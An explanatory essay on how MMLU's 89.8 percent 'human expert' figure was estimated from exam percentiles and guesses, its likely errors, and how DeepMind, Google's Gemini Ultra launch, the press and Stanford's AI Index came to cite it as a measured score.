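# MMLU's 89.8 percent human expert score: an estimate cited as a measurement

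## What MMLU tests and how its authors arrived at 89.8 percent

Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding, or MMLU, is a multiple-choice test for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Its 15,908 questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics and world religions to virology and professional law. Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, released it with colleagues in September 2020. It became the field's standard test, and for several years developers quoted an MMLU score with nearly every new model. Mai and Liang (2024) complained in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that inconsistent methods made these scores hard to compare. Leading models now score above 90 percent.

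Hendrycks and his co-authors estimated MMLU's human expert score of 89.8 percent, partly from the results of real exams and partly by guessing. No group of experts sat the test to produce it. They explained the estimate in one paragraph. Writers often cite the number beside models' scores as the level that experts achieve, and Google said in December 2023 that its Gemini Ultra model was the first to beat human experts on MMLU.

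### The questions

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MMLU to test how much academic and professional knowledge a model picks up just from reading large amounts of text. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for professional exams. Some subjects come at more than one level, such as elementary, high school and college mathematics.

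Every question has four options, one of which counts as correct. Here is one from high school statistics, in slightly different words:

> Jonathan's score of 80 on an exam puts him at the 90th percentile. The teacher then gives every student five extra points. At which percentile is Jonathan now?
>
> (A) 80th  (B) 85th  (C) 90th  (D) 95th

The answer is C, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their ranking. Other questions require knowledge that few people outside a profession have. One in anatomy is "What is the embryological origin of the hyoid bone?" (the second and third pharyngeal arches). Another, in clinical knowledge, is about how many times to try inserting a tube into a patient's vein before handing over to a senior colleague.

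A model's final score is the percentage of questions it gets right on a test set of 14,079. Most of MMLU's other questions are for adjusting a model's settings, and a few in each subject serve as solved examples. In the usual procedure, known as five-shot, the prompt includes five of these examples before each question.

Blind guessing gives 25 percent on average. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored 43.9 percent. A test-taker who guesses at random whenever they don't know an answer would get that score by knowing about a quarter of the answers. GPT-3 got 47.4 percent in college medicine but only 29.9 percent in elementary mathematics, and it did hardly better than chance on some questions of law and morality.

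### The paragraph on human accuracy

Human scores on such a test depend on who takes it, and "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" starts with people who have no special training. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, scored 34.5 percent. By the same know-or-guess reckoning, such a worker knows about one answer in eight. GPT-3 scored more than nine points higher, so if "human level" meant the level of these workers, a model had already passed it when the test came out.

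The authors then turn to experts, and from this point on nobody is answering MMLU questions. Their example is the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which doctors in the US must pass in order to practise. Questions of this kind make up MMLU's professional medicine subject. The authors put accuracy at the 95th percentile of the real exam at around 87 percent. (The 95th percentile is the score that 95 percent of an exam's takers do not exceed, so this is roughly where the top twentieth begins.)

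"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" estimates expert-level accuracy from the exams that supplied MMLU's questions. It uses the accuracy of the 95th-percentile test-taker where that figure is available and "an educated guess" where it isn't. Together, these figures give an estimate of "approximately 89.8%".

The calculation is presumably a weighted average, which one can write as

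$$E = \sum_{s=1}^{57} w_s a_s, \qquad \sum_{s=1}^{57} w_s = 1,$$

where $a_s$ is the expert figure for subject $s$ and $w_s$ is the weight of that subject in the total. Each $a_s$ is either an exam percentile or a guess. The authors print exactly one of them, the 87 percent for medicine, and none of the weights. Since 87 is below 89.8, at least some of the figures they did not print must be higher than the final estimate.

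The paper gives two figures for human performance a few lines apart, and they are of quite different kinds. Crowd workers took at least part of the test and scored 34.5 percent. The 89.8 percent is the authors' estimate of how well experts would do, based on other people's results on other exams and, where there were no such results, on their own sense of what was plausible. They were open about this, using the words "estimate", "approximately" and "educated guess".

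Some guessing was unavoidable. The subject named "miscellaneous" includes agriculture and pop culture, and pop culture has no licensing exam that would supply a 95th percentile score. In "moral scenarios", the test-taker reads two one-line stories and decides in which the narrator does something clearly wrong. In one example, the narrator drives very fast, first on a racetrack and then in the suburbs. It is hard to say who would count as an expert on such questions, let alone what score a top expert would get.

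### What the authors left out

"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" has no table of expert figures by subject, so readers can't redo the calculation. It also doesn't say how many of the 57 figures were guessed, and an estimate that rests on five guesses would deserve much more trust than one that rests on forty.

"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" gives no source or year for the percentiles that do come from exams, not even for the 87 percent in medicine. This is a little odd, because its authors published a list of where the questions came from.

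The test set averages 247 questions per subject, but the subjects vary in size, so the expert score depends on whether each subject counts equally or each question does. Suppose a test had two subjects, one with 100 questions on which experts score 95 percent, and one with 900 questions on which they score 80 percent. The expert score would be 87.5 percent if the subjects counted equally and 81.5 percent if the questions did. The gap would probably be smaller for MMLU, which has 57 subjects, but nobody can calculate it without the figures for each subject.

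The 89.8 percent estimate has no error range. An average of 57 rough figures will nearly always have a decimal, so the one in 89.8 is not evidence of precision.

The crowd-worker score is a real test result, but "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" describes it in even less detail than the estimate. The paper doesn't report how many workers took part or how many questions each one answered. No one gets through 14,079 questions in a sitting, so the workers must have divided them up or seen only a sample, and a sample could have leaned towards easy or hard subjects. It would also help to know whether the workers could look up answers, whether they saw the five solved examples that models see, and whether they earned more for correct answers, since a flat rate per question gives workers little reason to think for long about a hard one.

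In 2020 the accuracy of the expert estimate mattered very little. GPT-3 scored about 46 points below it, so the conclusion that models were far from expert level would have held even if the estimate had been wrong by ten points. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" was about models and included the human figure to give a sense of scale. It examined the models more carefully. For example, it compared GPT-3's confidence in its answers with its accuracy in each subject and found gaps of up to 24 percentage points.

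Still, it is possible to estimate a human score from exam results and show the working, as *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) does for a test made up of questions from teachers' exams. The researchers had the results of more than 25,000 teachers from 2017 to 2021, but only as averages for whole exams, so they gave each question the average accuracy of the exam it came from. All four methods they tried put the score of a trainee teacher at around 50 percent. They advised caution about the figure, partly because teachers normally sit exams only in the subjects they teach, so no single teacher answers the whole test.

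Their task was easier than the one Hendrycks and his co-authors faced. They were estimating how the average teacher would do, not the top 5 percent, and they had real results for the exams they used. But readers can see what went into the 50 percent and object to a particular step, whereas for the 89.8 percent they have only the result.

### Three versions of the paper

The first version of the paper had no paragraph on human accuracy. The authors posted three versions on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before or alongside formal publication, and only the last includes human scores.

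The first version of the MMLU paper went up on 7 September 2020. Its abstract stated that the best models still needed substantial improvements on all 57 subjects to reach "human-level" accuracy, but the paper gave no human score. Two days later, the technology news site Synced (2020) reported the test's 15,908 questions and 57 topics, also without a human score.

Two weeks later, on 21 September, the authors posted a second version, in which they changed "human-level" in the abstract to "expert-level". They still gave no figure for expert-level performance in the description of the test, the discussion, the conclusion or the appendices. In the discussion they wrote that models "do not match expert-level performance on any subject", although they had not published an expert score for any of the 57 subjects. The claim was still safe because the models were doing so badly.

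The change of word was sensible. Crowd workers scored 34.5 percent and GPT-3 scored 43.9, so the original abstract would have been hard to defend, at least for the test as a whole. The authors changed the word in September and published the crowd workers' score in January, and nothing in the paper indicates that the score prompted the change.

The third version, dated 12 January 2021, is the one for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main conferences in machine learning. It is the first to include the paragraph with the 34.5, 87 and 89.8 percent figures. It also adds a number in brackets to the sentence in the discussion, which now refers to "expert-level performance (90%)". The figure is rounded, and the words "approximately" and "educated guess" do not appear near it. This wording was in the original paper before anyone else had cited the number,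 and anyone who read only the discussion could have taken 90 percent for a test result.

It is not known why the authors added the paragraph. A reviewer for the conference may have asked how people do on the test, since the paper compares models with experts. The dates don't settle whether one did. A notice of 30 December 2020 from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley lists the paper as accepted by ICLR (CHAI 2020), so the conference had made its decision about two weeks before the third version went up. But authors can revise a paper while it is under review, and the paragraph may be older than the version in which it was published.

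The late addition of the figure has led to a small but common dating error. People usually cite the paper by the year of its first version, as Mai and Liang do with "Hendrycks et al, 2020". That year is correct for the test but wrong for the 89.8 percent. Because arXiv lists a paper under the date of its first version but shows visitors the latest text, the January 2021 paragraph appears under a September 2020 date. This makes it look as if MMLU had an expert score from the start, when it had no human score of any kind for its first four months.

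## What the estimate stands for and how far it could be off

Of the 57 figures in the weighted average, only the 87 percent for medicine is public, so outsiders can try to check only that one.

### The 87 percent for medicine

The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) consists of three exams, called Steps. Step 1 covers basic science, Step 2 Clinical Knowledge (Step 2 CK) covers what a doctor needs to know to treat patients under supervision, and Step 3 covers unsupervised practice. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't say which one they meant. In its guidelines for interpreting scores, USMLE (2024) reports results on a scale from 1 to 300, not as percentages of correct answers. The 95th percentile on Step 2 CK is a score of 270. Step 1 has been graded only as pass or fail since January 2022. According to USMLE's *Scores & Transcripts* web page, candidates typically need to answer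 about 60 percent of the questions correctly to pass.

A medical educator's blog post, The Sheriff of Sodium's *How is the three-digit USMLE score calculated?* (2020), gets closer. It draws on a paper by researchers at the National Board of Medical Examiners about how many wrong options a question should have. The paper's data came from an unnamed physician licensing exam of about 320 questions, which looked to the blogger a lot like Step 2 CK. Average scores on the different versions of the exam ranged from 73.4 to 74.8 percent correct, with standard deviations of 8.3 to 8.9 points.

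That is enough for a rough reconstruction. In a normal distribution the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, which here gives a range from

$$73.4 + 1.645 \times 8.3 \approx 87.1 \quad \text{to} \quad 74.8 + 1.645 \times 8.9 \approx 89.4.$$

Real top scores are not quite that far above the average. On USMLE's own scale, 270 is about 1.5 standard deviations above the recent average, and using 1.5 instead of 1.645 changes the range to 86 to 88 percent. So 87 percent is a believable score for a strong candidate on Step 2 CK, whether or not the MMLU figure came from this calculation.

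Doing the same for law is harder, and law matters more. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) lists 1,534 professional law questions among the test set's 14,042, more than for any other subject. (Its total is slightly below the 14,079 in the original paper.) American bar exams include a national multiple-choice part, and The Bar Examiner's *The Multistate Bar Examination (MBE)* (2026) reports its results as scaled scores, which adjust for differences in difficulty between versions. In July 2025 the mean was 142.4 and the standard deviation 17.9. That would put the 95th percentile at about 172, but the published averages don't show how many correct answers a 172 requires.

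The GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, also has scaled scores. Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school pupils take for college credit, are graded from 1 to 5. In many subjects more than 5 percent of pupils get a 5, so the grade alone can't show how many questions the 95th-percentile pupil got right. Even for subjects with a real exam, the estimate would often have needed a conversion from scores to percentages, and "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" doesn't describe one.

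### Top candidates and experts

USMLE bases its percentiles on first-time test takers from accredited medical schools in the US and Canada, so the 95th-percentile candidate on Step 2 CK is an outstanding medical student. The little evidence there is suggests that an experienced doctor would score lower, although most people would expect the opposite.

The Sheriff of Sodium mentions in passing that medical faculty who set the passing score for Step 2 CK once took a block of its questions under standard conditions and got 67 percent right. That is below the average candidate's 74 percent and 20 points below the figure used in MMLU's estimate. The account is second-hand and gives no other details about the group, so the exact number is somewhat uncertain.

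Experts' own mistakes also show up in research on how they set pass marks. Margolis, Mee and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Content Knowledge on Angoff-Style Standard Setting Judgments*, had experts answer questions from medical licensing exams and then judge how likely a barely competent candidate would be to get each one right. Their judgments varied with whether they had answered correctly themselves. In a conference talk on a set of 45 questions, Margolis, Clauser and colleagues (2015) reported that judges rated a candidate's chances lower on the questions they had got wrong. This effect can only show up if experts miss a fair number of questions.

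The likely reason is that a licensing exam covers all of medicine. A cardiologist may not have thought about obstetrics for fifteen years, while the students have just revised everything. If practitioners in all four of MMLU's "professional" subjects (accounting, law, medicine and psychology) scored 20 points below the top candidates, the overall estimate would be too high for practitioners by 1.4 points if each subject counts equally, or 3.8 points if each question does.

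In the high-school subjects the error probably runs the other way, making the estimate too low. These 14 subjects make up about a quarter of MMLU under either weighting, and "expert-level" in them means the level of a teenager who is good at exams. One biology question asks which pair of body parts does not share an evolutionary origin, and the answer is the forelegs of an insect and the forelimbs of a dog. A biology professor would presumably find a paper of such questions easier than even a very good pupil would. If professors scored 97 percent where the top pupils scored 92, the overall estimate would be about 1.2 points too low for professors.

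### The subjects without an exam

MMLU has 25 subjects with a level in their name (elementary, high school, college or professional), and most readers could fairly easily think of a matching exam for these. Hendrycks and colleagues took the professional psychology questions, for instance, from practice material for the psychologists' licensing exam. The other 32 subjects, which make up 56 percent of the subjects and 49 percent of the questions, have no level in their name. Some of them could still be matched to an exam, since engineers sit licensing tests and medical students have to learn anatomy, but many have no obvious match. This is a rough count based only on the names, and it may not match Hendrycks and colleagues' own division between percentiles and guesses.

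"Moral scenarios" is the largest of them, with 895 questions. They come from a dataset called ETHICS, which tests whether a model can predict widespread moral intuitions, so a moral philosopher with unusual views might score lower than someone with no training in philosophy. "Miscellaneous" has 783 questions, including one about which of four meals takes the most land to produce. "Global facts" includes a question on what share of the world's one-year-olds had been vaccinated against some disease as of 2017, with 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent as the options. When Gema and colleagues checked questions in this subject, they had to look up almost all of them, and for several they found sources that contradicted each other. An expert could plausibly score 70 percent or 95 percent here.

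An invented example shows how much such guesses matter. Suppose that half the weight rests on real exams with an average of 88 percent, and half on guesses with an average of $g$. To arrive at the published figure, the authors would need

$$0.5 \times 88 + 0.5 \times g = 89.8, \quad \text{so} \quad g = 91.6.$$

For "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" to arrive at 89.8 percent, its guesses for subjects without exam results would have had to be higher, on average, than its figures for subjects with them. If the guesses make up half of the average and were 5 points too high, the total would be 2.5 points too high, and the correct figure would be 87.3 percent. If they were 5 points too low, it would be 92.3 percent.

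This assumes that the guesses all err in the same direction. If each of 32 guesses were instead off by about 5 points at random, some too high and some too low, most of the error would cancel and the overall average would typically be off by only half a point. But the same small group of people presumably made all the guesses, with the same idea of what an expert is, so the guesses may well err in the same direction.

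### A panel of 57 specialists

Even if all 57 figures were exactly right, their average of 89.8 percent would be the score of a panel of 57 specialists, each answering only the questions in their own subject. An expert in the usual sense would not score that high on the whole test, because the top candidates in the medical exam are not the top candidates in law or accounting.

Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that people master several subjects but lack GPT-3's breadth. A doctor who got 90 percent in ten subjects close to medicine and 50 percent in the other 47 would average 57 percent. If she did no better than the crowd workers in those 47, her average would be 44 percent, about what GPT-3 scored in 2020. A person at the 95th percentile in all 57 subjects would be far rarer than one in twenty, and may not exist.

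A panel of specialists is a reasonable comparison for a model, since someone with a legal question can ask a lawyer and doesn't need the lawyer to know any virology. But as a prediction of any one expert's score on the whole of MMLU, 89.8 percent is far too high, probably by tens of points. None of the other errors in the estimate is nearly that large.

### Practice questions and real exams

Candidates earn their percentiles on real exams, but MMLU consists largely of practice questions and course material. Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), of the National Board of Medical Examiners, examined this difference in *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment*, after news reports that ChatGPT had passed the US medical licensing exam (USMLE). They pointed out that no AI system had taken an actual USMLE, because the questions are secret. The researchers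 behind those reports had used sample questions and other practice material.

Even official USMLE samples can differ in difficulty from the real exams. Their questions all come from past exams, but USMLE controls the overall difficulty of a sample set less strictly than that of an exam. Yaneva and colleagues found the samples for Step 1 and Step 2 CK about as hard as the exams and the Step 3 sample notably easier. They trusted unofficial material less. Most of MedQA, another medical question set used in AI research, comes from test-preparation websites, and Yaneva and colleagues saw no basis for comparing MedQA scores with the exam's passing standard.

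So it is hard to say whether a candidate who gets 87 percent on the real exam would do better or worse on MMLU's version. MMLU's questions give the candidate a small advantage because they have four options, while the figures behind the 87 to 89 percent reconstruction are for questions with five. If candidates either know the answer or guess at random, a score of 87 percent with five options becomes 87.8 percent with four.

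### Errors in the answer key

MMLU also contains faulty questions, on which experts can lose marks without making a mistake. Gema and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from each subject, and 14 experts checked the resulting 5,700. The experts searched for the original source of each question and, if they couldn't find it, for evidence in textbooks or on official websites. They then checked, in this order, whether the question was clear, whether the options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether that option matched MMLU's key.

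They estimated that 6.49 percent of MMLU's questions are faulty, after allowing for the different sizes of the subjects:

| Fault | Share of MMLU | How it can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% | An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that isn't there |
| Unclear options | 0.44% | One option has become two in copying |
| No correct option | 0.62% | The correct option disappeared when five options became four |
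| Several correct options | 1.54% | Two logical formulas are equivalent, but only one earns the mark |
| Wrong key | 1.42% | The source gives B as the answer and MMLU gives C |

With 100 questions per subject, chance alone could put the total off by about a point in either direction. The checking also involves judgment. Three annotators independently rated five of the subjects, and their agreement on the type of error ranged from 0.64 in human sexuality to 0.96 in formal logic, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

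The faults are spread very unevenly across subjects. Gema and colleagues found none in their samples from nine subjects, including philosophy and college physics, and only one in professional medicine. In virology, 57 of the 100 sampled questions were faulty, including 33 with the wrong key. Professional law had 18 faulty questions in its sample, but it has so many questions in the full test that it accounts for about 30 percent of the estimated total faults.

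A simple formula shows what wrong keys do to a person's score. Let $p$ be the share of questions that the person really answers correctly, and $e$ the share with a wrong key. The person gets a mark for a correct answer when the key is right. When the key is wrong, they get one only by making a mistake and happening to choose the same wrong option as the key, which is one of three. The expected score is

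$$p(1-e) + \frac{(1-p)\,e}{3}.$$

With $p = 0.898$ and $e = 0.065$, the score comes to 84.2 percent, more than five points below the estimate. That is the largest effect the faults could reasonably have, because it treats every faulty question as having a wrong key. If we count only the 1.42 percent of questions that do have a wrong key, the score is 88.6 percent.

The truth is probably in between. An expert has to guess between two options when both are correct, and among all of them when none is. An unclear question might have no effect on the score, or it might also force a blind guess. On those assumptions, experts would score between about 86 and 87.5 percent. The reduction applies because the percentiles come from professionally run exams, which presumably have far fewer wrong answer keys. The 89.8 percent estimate is therefore a few points too high as a forecast of how specialists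 would score on MMLU as it stands, even if it reflects their knowledge exactly.

By the same formula, the 33 wrong answer keys in virology would alone lower the score of a virologist who knows 95 percent of the answers to about 64 percent. Faulty questions also lowered models' scores. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 60 percent on the full virology sample and 91 percent on the questions without faults.

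In professional law and formal logic, Gema and colleagues found that some models did as well or better on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. They suggest that the models may have memorised MMLU's answers during training. A model that has seen the answer key can then be marked right on a faulty question where an expert who knows the subject is marked wrong.

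## How the estimate came to be cited as a score that experts achieved

Hendrycks and colleagues explained their 89.8 percent estimate when they published it in January 2021, but other writers copied the number and left out some or all of the explanation. For about two years the omissions made little difference, because no model scored near 89.8 percent.

### Two tables from DeepMind

In December 2021 the AI lab DeepMind presented a language model called Gopher, which scored 60.0 percent on MMLU. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) includes a table that compares Gopher with older models and with people. The table lists the crowd workers' 34.5 percent as "Average human rater" and the 89.8 percent estimate as "Average human expert performance".

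In the caption, Rae and colleagues wrote that this expert figure "is estimated *per task* based upon published exam results and averaged". So "average" probably means an average over MMLU's 57 subjects, which would be correct. But a reader who sees the label next to "Average human rater" is likely to take 89.8 percent for the score of an average expert, when it is meant to be the score of someone near the top 5 percent. The caption also doesn't mention that some subjects had no exam results and that their figures were guesses.

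Three months later DeepMind presented Chinchilla, a smaller model that scored 67.6 percent, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). The paper used the same label and number, but its caption dropped the word "estimated" and described the human figures only as "taken from" Hendrycks and colleagues.

Both tables also include forecasts from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor and MMLU co-author, ran in 2021. The 73 forecasters expected the best model to score 57.1 percent by June 2022 and 63.4 percent by June 2023. Gopher passed the 2022 forecast six months early, and Chinchilla passed the 2023 forecast fifteen months early. In his reports on the contest, Steinhardt rounded expert performance to 90 percent and marked the figure as approximate. The contest didn't depend on it, because the forecasters were predicting models'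 scores.

Some writers kept more of the explanation. In a 2023 post that also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI blog Planned Obsolescence described 89.8 percent as "expert-level" within each subject, which it defined as the 95th percentile of human test takers. The post doesn't mention the guesses. Wikipedia's article on MMLU calls the figure an estimate.

### Google's claim for Gemini Ultra

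GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 86.4 percent, and the exact value of the expert estimate started to matter. On 6 December 2023 Google announced its Gemini models. Pichai and Hassabis (2023), in *Introducing Gemini*, wrote that the largest, Gemini Ultra, had scored 90.0 percent and was "the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU". They didn't give the experts' score in the text of the post, so readers couldn't see how small the lead was.

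Google's product page for Gemini lists 90.0 percent for Gemini Ultra, 89.8 percent for "Human expert (MMLU)" and 86.4 percent for GPT-4. A footnote says that the earlier models' scores come from different prompting techniques, but the human score has no footnote. The claim that Gemini Ultra outperformed human experts also appears on Google DeepMind's *Gemini Ultra* page.

The technical report, *Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023), is more careful in its results section, where the team wrote that human expert performance "is gauged at 89.8% by the benchmark authors". This correctly attributes the number to Hendrycks and colleagues, but "gauged" could mean either measured or estimated, and the sentence doesn't mention percentiles or guesses. In the abstract, which far more people read, the team wrote without attribution that Gemini Ultra was the first model to achieve "human-expert performance" on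 MMLU.

Some of the people involved had co-written the Gopher paper two years earlier, which worded this more clearly in a table caption. They include Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Sebastian Borgeaud, the second author of both DeepMind papers, who co-led Gemini's work on text. But the Gopher paper has 80 authors, and any of them may not have remembered the caption.

### How CoT@32 works

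Gemini Ultra scored 90.04 percent with a procedure that Google called CoT@32. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, meaning that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. For each question, the procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers the question 32 times, each time with a new chain of thought. The chains differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
2. A program counts how many chains arrive at A, B, C and D.
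3. If the most popular option has a large enough share of the 32 votes, it becomes the model's answer.
4. If it doesn't, the program ignores the votes and uses the option that the model considers most likely when it answers directly, without any reasoning.

With a threshold of 60 percent, for example, the answer is B if 24 of the 32 chains (75 percent) choose it. If the votes split 12, 9, 7 and 4, the leading option has only 37.5 percent, so the direct answer counts instead. Google set the real threshold separately for each model, using MMLU questions outside the final test.

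The model gets only one final answer per question, so it can't score a point just because one of its 32 attempts was right. Letting it reason first also seems fair, since human exam candidates think before they answer too, but they don't usually work through each question 32 times. The procedure takes about 450,000 chains of thought for the whole test set.

Google also ran GPT-4 through the procedure, and the Gemini Team published scores for several ways of taking the test:

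| Procedure | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five-shot, the usual procedure | 83.7% | 86.4% (OpenAI's own figure) |
| Direct answers, in Google's comparison of methods | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Majority vote of 32 chains, with no threshold | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| CoT@32 | 90.04% | 87.29% |

Gemini Ultra is ahead only in the last row. With the usual procedure, it scored 2.7 points below GPT-4 and 6.1 points below the expert estimate, so the claim that it outperformed human experts depends entirely on CoT@32.

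It is a little surprising that CoT@32 helped Gemini Ultra so much, because neither direct answering nor plain voting scored above 85 percent on its own. CoT@32 and direct answering can differ only on questions where the chains mostly agree, so the six-point gain over direct answering comes from those questions. CoT@32 and plain voting can differ only where the chains disagree, so the five-point gain over voting comes from there. When the chains disagreed, Gemini Ultra's direct answers were therefore right on about 700 more questions over the whole test than its majority answers. For GPT-4, using direct answers in those cases made almost no difference. The Gemini Team had designed the procedure on the theory that inconsistent reasoning can lower a model's accuracy.

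### A margin of 34 questions

The difference between 90.04 and 89.8 percent is 0.24 percentage points. On a test set of 14,079 questions, that is

$$0.0024 \times 14{,}079 \approx 34 \text{ questions}.$$

Even if the expert figure were exact, this would be a narrow lead. MMLU's questions are a sample of all the questions one could ask about its subjects, and a different sample of the same size would have given a slightly different score. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error:

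$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{14{,}079}} \approx 0.0025, \text{ or } 0.25 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The lead is about one standard error, so a model whose true accuracy was exactly 89.8 percent would score 90.04 percent or higher about one time in six.

Other uncertainties are larger. If Gema and colleagues' estimate of the error rate is right, about 900 of the test questions are faulty, and the answer key is wrong for some 200 of those. The model may also have seen some of the questions in training, since they come from public websites. The Gemini Team searched for leaked test data, found what they called minor issues, and warned that leaks can affect such scores. In their example from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, a hundred extra training steps on extracts from certain websites took Gemini Ultra to 96.0 percent, compared with the 87.8 percent that Google chose to report. This doesn't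 show that anything similar happened with MMLU, but a small leak could account for 34 questions.

The expert figure is far less certain than Gemini Ultra's score, because errors in the guesses behind the figure could plausibly shift it by 2.5 points, about ten times Gemini Ultra's lead.

Gemini Ultra may still have beaten most human experts easily, since working professionals may well score below the 95th percentile of exam candidates. But it may not have been the first model to do so. If specialists would score about 86 percent on MMLU with its faulty questions, which is plausible, GPT-4 had already matched them nearly nine months earlier. "First" is the weakest part of Google's claim, because it is true only if experts would score between 87.29 and 90.04 percent, going by both models' CoT@32 scores, or between 86.4 and 90.04 percent, going by the scores on the product page.

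In Google's defence, it published nearly all the information needed for this criticism. It reported Gemini Ultra's five-shot score, which was lower than GPT-4's, tested GPT-4 with the new procedure as well, and described in an appendix how much each part of the procedure contributed. Outsiders couldn't have produced Gemini Ultra's scores themselves that day, because Google was still doing safety checks and had not released the model. But the claim that spread was the headline one, which was much simpler than the evidence.

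### What the press made of it

Gizmodo's *Gemini is better than anything OpenAI has on deck* reported that at the launch, Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, told a press conference that Gemini was the first AI model to outperform human experts on MMLU, "with a score of over 90%". Davidson's article in the Australian Financial Review was headlined *Google's new AI chatbot beats OpenAI, human experts in tests* (2023).

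Some journalists claimed more than Google had. New Atlas reported that Google was claiming to outperform both GPT-4 and human experts "on nearly all major tests". Google had made that claim about GPT-4, but its claim about human experts was for MMLU. New Atlas also gave the 89.8 percent figure and added, "That's experts, not the average human." Bathgate's *Google Gemini shows tech giant is still in the generative AI race*, on the trade site ITPro, states in its subheading that Gemini Ultra outperforms "humans" on "benchmarks like MMLU", which broadens the claim from experts on one test to people in general on several.

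The oddest version is from Future Timeline (2023), a website about technology and the future: "A human expert is defined as 89.8%." This is probably loose wording, but it is closer to the truth than most of the others, because Hendrycks and colleagues defined an expert as the 95th-percentile candidate and estimated a score from that definition.

Some of the coverage was critical. Freethink's *Google's new Gemini AI beats GPT-4 in 30 of 32 tests* points out that Gemini Ultra's lead over GPT-4 was often only a percentage point or two. It also quotes Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, who doubted that Gemini was substantially more capable. Both objections concern the comparison with GPT-4. Gemini Ultra's lead over human experts was smaller still, at a quarter of a point.

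The most detailed criticism came in July 2024, in The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests*. The article opens with Google's claim about human experts, then examines what MMLU and similar tests contain. Its reporters objected that many of the questions come from amateur websites, and found disturbing ones, including a "moral scenarios" question about cooking a baby. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argued that the makers of such tests haven't shown that the tests measure understanding. A Google spokesperson replied that the company's papers disclose that academic benchmarks are "not foolproof", and Hendrycks declined to answer questions.

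These objections are to the test, not the human score. If Bender is right, it matters little whether experts would get 80 or 90 percent, so she understandably didn't discuss the experts. But her criticism gave readers who still trusted the test no reason to doubt that experts had taken it.

### From expert level to human level

Reports that summarise the field kept citing the number for longer than news stories did. The best known is the annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The introduction to its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* describes Gemini Ultra as the first language model to reach "human-level performance" on MMLU. In the chapter on technical performance, the report calls 89.8 percent "MMLU's human baseline" and shows it as a line across a chart, without explaining in that section that it was an estimate.

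This wording also omits the word "expert". The omission matters because the crowd workers' score is a human level too, and it is 55 points lower than the expert estimate. Stanford HAI linked to a source with the correct description, the third version of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper, which explains the estimate.

A chart in the same report shows AI's progress on nine tests as a percentage of the human baseline. On this scale, Gemini Ultra's MMLU score is 100.3 percent. The chart presents MMLU's estimate in the same way as the baselines of tests such as SQuAD, a reading test for which people answered the questions.

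Others then copied from Stanford. In its coverage of the report, the news site DailyAI stated that "the human baseline score on the MMLU is 89.8%" and that MMLU had been the leading AI benchmark since 2019, the year before it came out. The wrong year is in the Stanford report too, which suggests that DailyAI took both facts from there without looking at the original paper. (The mistake probably arose because Stanford's chart starts with a score of about 32 percent for GPT-2, a model from 2019.)

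A year later, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* was more critical of Google. It used Gemini Ultra as an example of how companies make comparisons between models unreliable, because Google had reported an MMLU score from a technique that other developers didn't use. It also noted that MMLU had done poorly in a study of how well researchers design and document benchmarks. Yet its overview of AI performance plotted models' MMLU results against a "human baseline".

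The investment firm BOND reproduced Stanford's MMLU data in a 2025 report on AI trends, under a heading about AI surpassing human levels of accuracy. A note below the chart called 89.8 percent "the generally-accepted benchmark for human performance", which by then was a fair account of how people used the number. But BOND didn't mention experts, exams or guesses in the note, and it cited Stanford's report as the chart's source, not the paper in which Hendrycks and colleagues had explained their estimate.

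## What measured human scores look like and what they allow one to claim

A human baseline is a human score to compare a model's score with, and the usual way to get one is to have people answer the test's questions. A few groups of non-experts have answered questions from MMLU, but no published study appears to have had specialists answer the questions in their own subjects.

### People who answered MMLU questions without help

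Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, studied whether people can get reliable answers out of a model that knows more than they do. For comparison, five people hired through a data-labelling company also answered 100 MMLU questions on their own, without web searches. Four of them averaged 57.2 percent, and a confidence-weighted vote among those four scored 66.0 percent.

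The fifth participant scored 84 percent. Bowman and colleagues left this person out of their results because the experiment was about people who know less than the model. They couldn't fully rule out cheating, but they thought the participant was just very good at trivia. With only 100 questions, the margin of error is about seven points, so the true figure may be anywhere from 77 to 91 percent. If the participant didn't cheat, one person who was good at trivia scored within six points of the 89.8 percent estimated for 57 specialists.

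The other four scored 23 points higher than Hendrycks and colleagues' crowd workers, although neither group had specialist training. Bowman and colleagues thought they were the first to test people on MMLU, so they apparently didn't know about the crowd workers' results. Their participants earned at least $20 an hour and sent in pages of questions and comments. The pilots also revealed recurring formatting errors in MMLU, which its maintainers then fixed.

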